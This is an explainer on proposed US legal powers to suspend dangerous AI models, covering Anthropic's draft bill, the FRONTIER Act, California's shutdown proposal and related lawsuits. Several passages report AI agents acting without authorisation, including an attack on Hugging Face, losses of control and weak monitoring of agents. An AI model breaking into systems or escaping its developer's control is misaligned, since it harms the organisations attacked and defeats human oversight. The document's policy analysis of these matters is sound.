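Anthropic's draft federal bill, whose 10^25 threshold David Sacks attacked, would have a judge decide whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition the federal trial court in Washington and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer,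 its users and the public.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would leave the Secretary of Commerce to decide whether a model is dangerous. Under section 8, the secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. According to a summary on PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days but could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach could bring up to ten years in prison.

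California's Government Operations Agency proposed in November that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would stay in force during court review, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

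| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A federal judge | The Secretary of Commerce | A state official |
| What they must find | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster of a listed size and cause | An imminent catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing control |
| The model during the dispute | Keeps running until the judge rules | Stops, or runs under restrictions | Stops, or runs under restrictions |

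None of these is law. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. In California, governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reports.

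### Anthropic's test, word by word

A judge applying Anthropic's test would have to make seven findings, and only the first is reliably a matter of counting.

| Words of the test | What the judge has to find | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Whether training used more than 10^25 operations | Countable fact |
| Foreseeable | Whether a reasonable person with the evidence would have expected harm like this | Judgement of degree |
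| Imminent | When the harm could happen, and whether that is soon enough | Prediction, then judgement of degree |
| Risk | How likely the harm is, and whether that is likely enough | Prediction, then judgement of degree |
| More than $1 billion in damage | The cost of an event that has not happened | Prediction |
| Death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The number of people it would hurt | Prediction |
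| From a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | How the harm would come about | Countable fact if it has begun, otherwise prediction |

The figures of $1 billion and 50 people would be fairly easy to apply if the law took effect after a disaster, but a judge deciding whether to halt a model would have to forecast whether the harm would reach them. Financial damage can be hard to measure even afterwards. Estimates of the cost of WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

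A test for imminent danger needs to define how soon the harm must be expected. American workplace safety law treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Under that definition, if an ordinary suit against an AI developer took two years, a threat 18 months away would be imminent. Without a definition, judges might require harm to be days or weeks away, which would work badly for biological weapons. A model might help someone plan an attack that takes a year of laboratory work. Early in that year the harm would not look imminent, and by the end the attacker would no longer need the model.

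The test, as reported, also sets no minimum probability, and this matters more than the burden of proof. Even if Commerce proved beyond any doubt that a model creates a 10 per cent chance of a qualifying cyberattack within three months, the judge would still have to decide whether that is a "risk" under the statute. Lawmakers could settle that by specifying a figure, but experts would still disagree about whether the chance was 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

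The draft's halt power depends on the risk of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, so the Hugging Face attack could support a halt even though it caused neither. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on his blog thezvi, seems to overlook this when he objects that such an attack would not trigger anything. Commerce could argue that agents which broke into one company might break into a hospital network next. But the attack would only be evidence for that forecast, and OpenAI could reply that it had since tightened its safeguards. If the judge found the two sides equally convincing, Commerce would lose because it would bear the burden of proof. The court could therefore still reach a decision, which makes the test manageable in the courts' sense of the word.

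### How judges weigh a harm that has not happened

Courts already grant orders to prevent future harm, and the leading American case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because they believed it injured whales. The Navy replied that nobody had documented such an injury there in 40 years. The lower courts had thought that a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough for a preliminary injunction if the plaintiffs had a strong case. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

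The justices then lifted the disputed restrictions without settling how many whales the sonar would hurt. They thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm, even if it was real. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that courts had traditionally used a sliding scale and had sometimes acted on a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff's legal case was very strong.

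A requirement of likely harm works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a 90-day halt would cost a developer and its customers $50 million, and would prevent a possible cyberattack that would do $1 billion in damage. On cost alone, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 5 per cent:

$50 million / $1 billion = 0.05

An expert who puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent would favour the halt, and one who puts it at 1 per cent would oppose it. If the attack would do $100 billion in damage, the break-even chance falls to 0.05 per cent, and both experts should favour the halt. Their disagreement therefore matters much more near the draft's $1 billion line than for a far larger disaster. A judge who required harm to be likely would refuse the order in all these cases, because neither expert thinks the attack is likely.

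Congress can write a different test, and Anthropic's draft may do so, since it refers to a "risk" of harm. If a statute doesn't clearly change the test, judges will apply the usual one. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the federal labour board wanted courts to grant injunctions more readily while it pursued a case against an employer. The Supreme Court held that the board had to meet the usual *Winter* test, and that judges should not simply adopt the board's preliminary view of the facts.

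Because of that ruling, the phrase "without deference" changes less than it seems to. An agency that asks a judge for an emergency order already gets little deference unless Congress has clearly provided for it. The requirement in Anthropic's draft that Commerce go to a judge at all is more important.

The instruction about harm is more unusual. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm to the public from leaving it running. A judge would already have considered the harm to the public in deciding whether the risk was serious enough. Still, the developer's lawyers could quote a statute that lists only the harm from blocking the model, and it would be easy to add the harm to the public.

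### Acting first and arguing later

American law already uses both sequences for dangerous workplaces, with review before an order in some cases and after it in others. If a factory inspector finds an imminent danger and the employer won't act, the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge for an order. The judge can grant a temporary one without hearing from the employer, but it expires within five days. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected area on the spot, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. In a 1975 case about the Old Ben coal company, a federal appeals court held that reviewers should uphold a mine inspector's finding unless he had abused his discretion.

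In both workplaces someone has to decide how dangerous a roof or a machine is, but a judge must be persuaded before the government can act against the factory, while a mine inspector can act first and be reviewed later for whether the action was reasonable. The FRONTIER Act and the California proposal follow the mining model, and a court reviewing the secretary's written finding would probably ask only whether it was reasonable and reasonably explained. If specialists were evenly split, as in the earlier example, Commerce would lose its petition under Anthropic's draft, but the secretary's order would probably stand.

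The sequence also changes who gains from delay. Suppose hearing the experts takes 60 days. Under Anthropic's draft, the model runs for those 60 days unless the judge grants a temporary order, so the developer has little reason to hurry. If an official has already stopped the model, the developer loses revenue every day. Since it also holds most of the evidence about what the model can do, it has a strong reason to hand that evidence over quickly. Stopping the model before the hearing may therefore be a better way to get evidence than a subpoena, which a company can answer with redacted documents.

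Acting first can also mean that the secretary's view of the model determines the outcome without any court reviewing it. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could lapse after 45 days, before a 60-day hearing had finished. Judges usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, although they make an exception for short-lived disputes that are likely to recur.

The US Constitution generally allows the government, in an emergency, to act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize 47 barrels of poultry from a cold store without a prior hearing, on the grounds that the meat was unfit to eat, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if it had been sound. But spoiled meat is cheap and easy to examine. A leading AI model can earn its developer billions of dollars a year, and when the order expires specialists may still disagree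 about whether the model is dangerous. A mistaken halt would therefore cost far more and be harder to prove mistaken.

California's proposed shutdown power avoids much of this difficulty. According to CalMatters, it would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. A court can check a refusal by reading the correspondence. If agents are attacking a bank and their developer has ignored two written demands to stop them, the judge doesn't need to predict what the model might do next year. The power would be much weaker against a model whose developer insists that nothing has gone wrong. CalMatters also reports that state officials accept it is hard to disable a model already running on outside servers.

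Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill at the other extreme, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". If capability alone were enough, without imminent harm, the department might be able to shut down most leading models, because their developers often say they cannot rule out dangerous abilities.

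### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Hashim thought Anthropic's draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, and Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. Unless Congress amended the law, judges would have to keep applying the same general words to new evidence as AI improved. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can change with time.

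Mowshowitz's main objection was that officials would have to argue their case before taking a model down. He wants them to be able to act first because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He also noted that the government would probably see inside a company only through an evaluator the company had chosen. This limited access weakens Commerce's position more than the wording of the test does. Commerce would need very good evidence to prove an imminent risk to a judge who owes it no deference, and the draft leaves much of the evidence with the company.

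Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI viewed the proposal more favourably. CNA quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also criticised the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves, because he expected this to make them compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days in a reply that Mowshowitz's post reproduces. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers and chemical risks. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, but conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic had taken its figures for damage and casualties from California law, and that it was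 probably time to re-evaluate them. He added that the draft, unlike the company's earlier proposals, responded to the summer's incidents by letting a court halt a model that a developer was using only internally. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement.

Cimino's firmest promise was that Anthropic would rewrite the bill's wording on state law, which was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On the halt test, he offered only to continue the discussion.

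His comparison with workplace safety partly helps the critics, because a federal judge can stop work at a factory for a few days without first hearing from the employer. If Anthropic's draft gave Commerce the same option, with a full hearing a week later, it would address much of Mowshowitz's objection and still leave the final decision to a judge.

### The June 2026 halt

The US government had already halted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without using any of these designs. Anthropic stopped access to them on 12 June 2026 because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, after 19 days, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

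The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which lets it restrict who outside the United States may receive sensitive technology. This was an odd way to take a model away from the public, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know what authority the department was relying on. Commerce does not seem to have published a technical finding about either model. When it withdrew the controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

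No judge had to approve the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, challenged them in federal court, but the department withdrew the restrictions after 18 days, less time than a court usually needs to hear expert evidence. The challenge might have failed anyway, because the main export-control statute, from 2018, exempts decisions under it from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. If the department used that statute, Legion would have had to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and a court could have decided either point without examining the models.

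The June halt was therefore easy to enforce and avoided a public dispute between experts, but only because nobody outside the government had a finding to dispute. Anthropic could not show that officials had misread a test if it was never told which test mattered. People who prefer the demanding procedure in Anthropic's draft can cite this episode. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson. He thinks Washington already takes models down first and argues later, and that a formal power with quick access to a court would be better than an improvised one.

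It is also unclear whether the draft would prevent a repeat. CNA reports that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could restrict exports instead of proving an imminent catastrophe to a judge.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November suit against OpenAI is the most prominent attempt so far to have a court judge how an AI company tests its models. It covers the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation. Attorney General Bonta relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so no one has to calculate how much compute was used to train the models or rate how dangerous they are.

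The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can compare OpenAI's safety promises with its conduct to show that the company misled people. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The state can also use logs and OpenAI's disclosures to show that agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. These are findings about the past, and experts should mostly agree on them.

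The nuisance claim requires more judgement. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, an interference with the public has to be substantial and unreasonable under California law, and the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI might answer that testing dangerous abilities in advance is a safety measure. A judge would have to weigh an uncertain harm against an uncertain benefit, and neither has a natural unit of measurement.

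Courts have done this kind of balancing before, but slowly. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued paint companies over lead paint in old houses. After a trial in 2013, a judge found a public nuisance and ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI's models would be many generations out of date before a case like that finished.

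Most of the technical difficulty comes from the remedies Bonta is seeking. He is asking for penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 reported losses of control counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI companies would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size, although the court could count violations differently. An order changing how OpenAI builds and tests models would matter far more. But California courts generally grant an injunction over past conduct only if that conduct is likely to happen again, so the court would have to predict how likely that is.

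OpenAI can point out that it has strengthened its safeguards and paused some training. California can cite the company's own research from the autumn, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press. The court does not defer to California's appraisal of the risk, because the state is the plaintiff, but California courts sometimes help a government that sues to enforce a statute. If the statute provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave harm.

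No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case by early December.

### Suits to stop development

Other plaintiffs want judges to stop companies from building more powerful models. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model. Their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement in a November filing to financial regulators that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident.

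Those warnings make it easy to show that harm was foreseeable, but they don't show that it is close. The order would also be hard to apply because capability has no single scale. Suppose a company tests a new version of its model on 20 benchmarks, and the new version is really no better or worse than the old one. If each score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least one will almost certainly rise. A ban on raising any score would therefore block nearly every change, including safety fixes. If the ban applied only when all 20 scores rose, the company could avoid it by making the model slightly worse at one task. The judge would have to choose the tests and decide how to combine the scores, which is a regulator's job.

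The case may end before it reaches that point. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its resources to counter a harmful practice, so the nonprofits will probably rely on that decision.

OpenAI has also argued that judges should not decide such questions. In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to stop the company from offering ChatGPT in the state until it demonstrated proper safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That argument is weaker against the attorneys general who are suing in their own states' courts, because the federal political question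 doctrine does not bind those courts.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over harm to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas also wants the court to halt testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

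Specialists have not agreed on how to test whether a model is aligned with human values, or even on whose values count. That might make the order simple to enforce. OpenAI would have to provide the assurance, and since nobody can yet do so, the judge would not need to choose between experts. The order would work as a complete ban on self-improving models, and the states would do better to ask for a ban openly, so that the judge could weigh its drawbacks.

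Florida's request is more practical. The state sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. If the judge named the overseer and listed the records the overseer could see, anyone could check whether OpenAI was complying, and the overseer would handle disagreements about what the models can do. The motion was still pending in mid-November.
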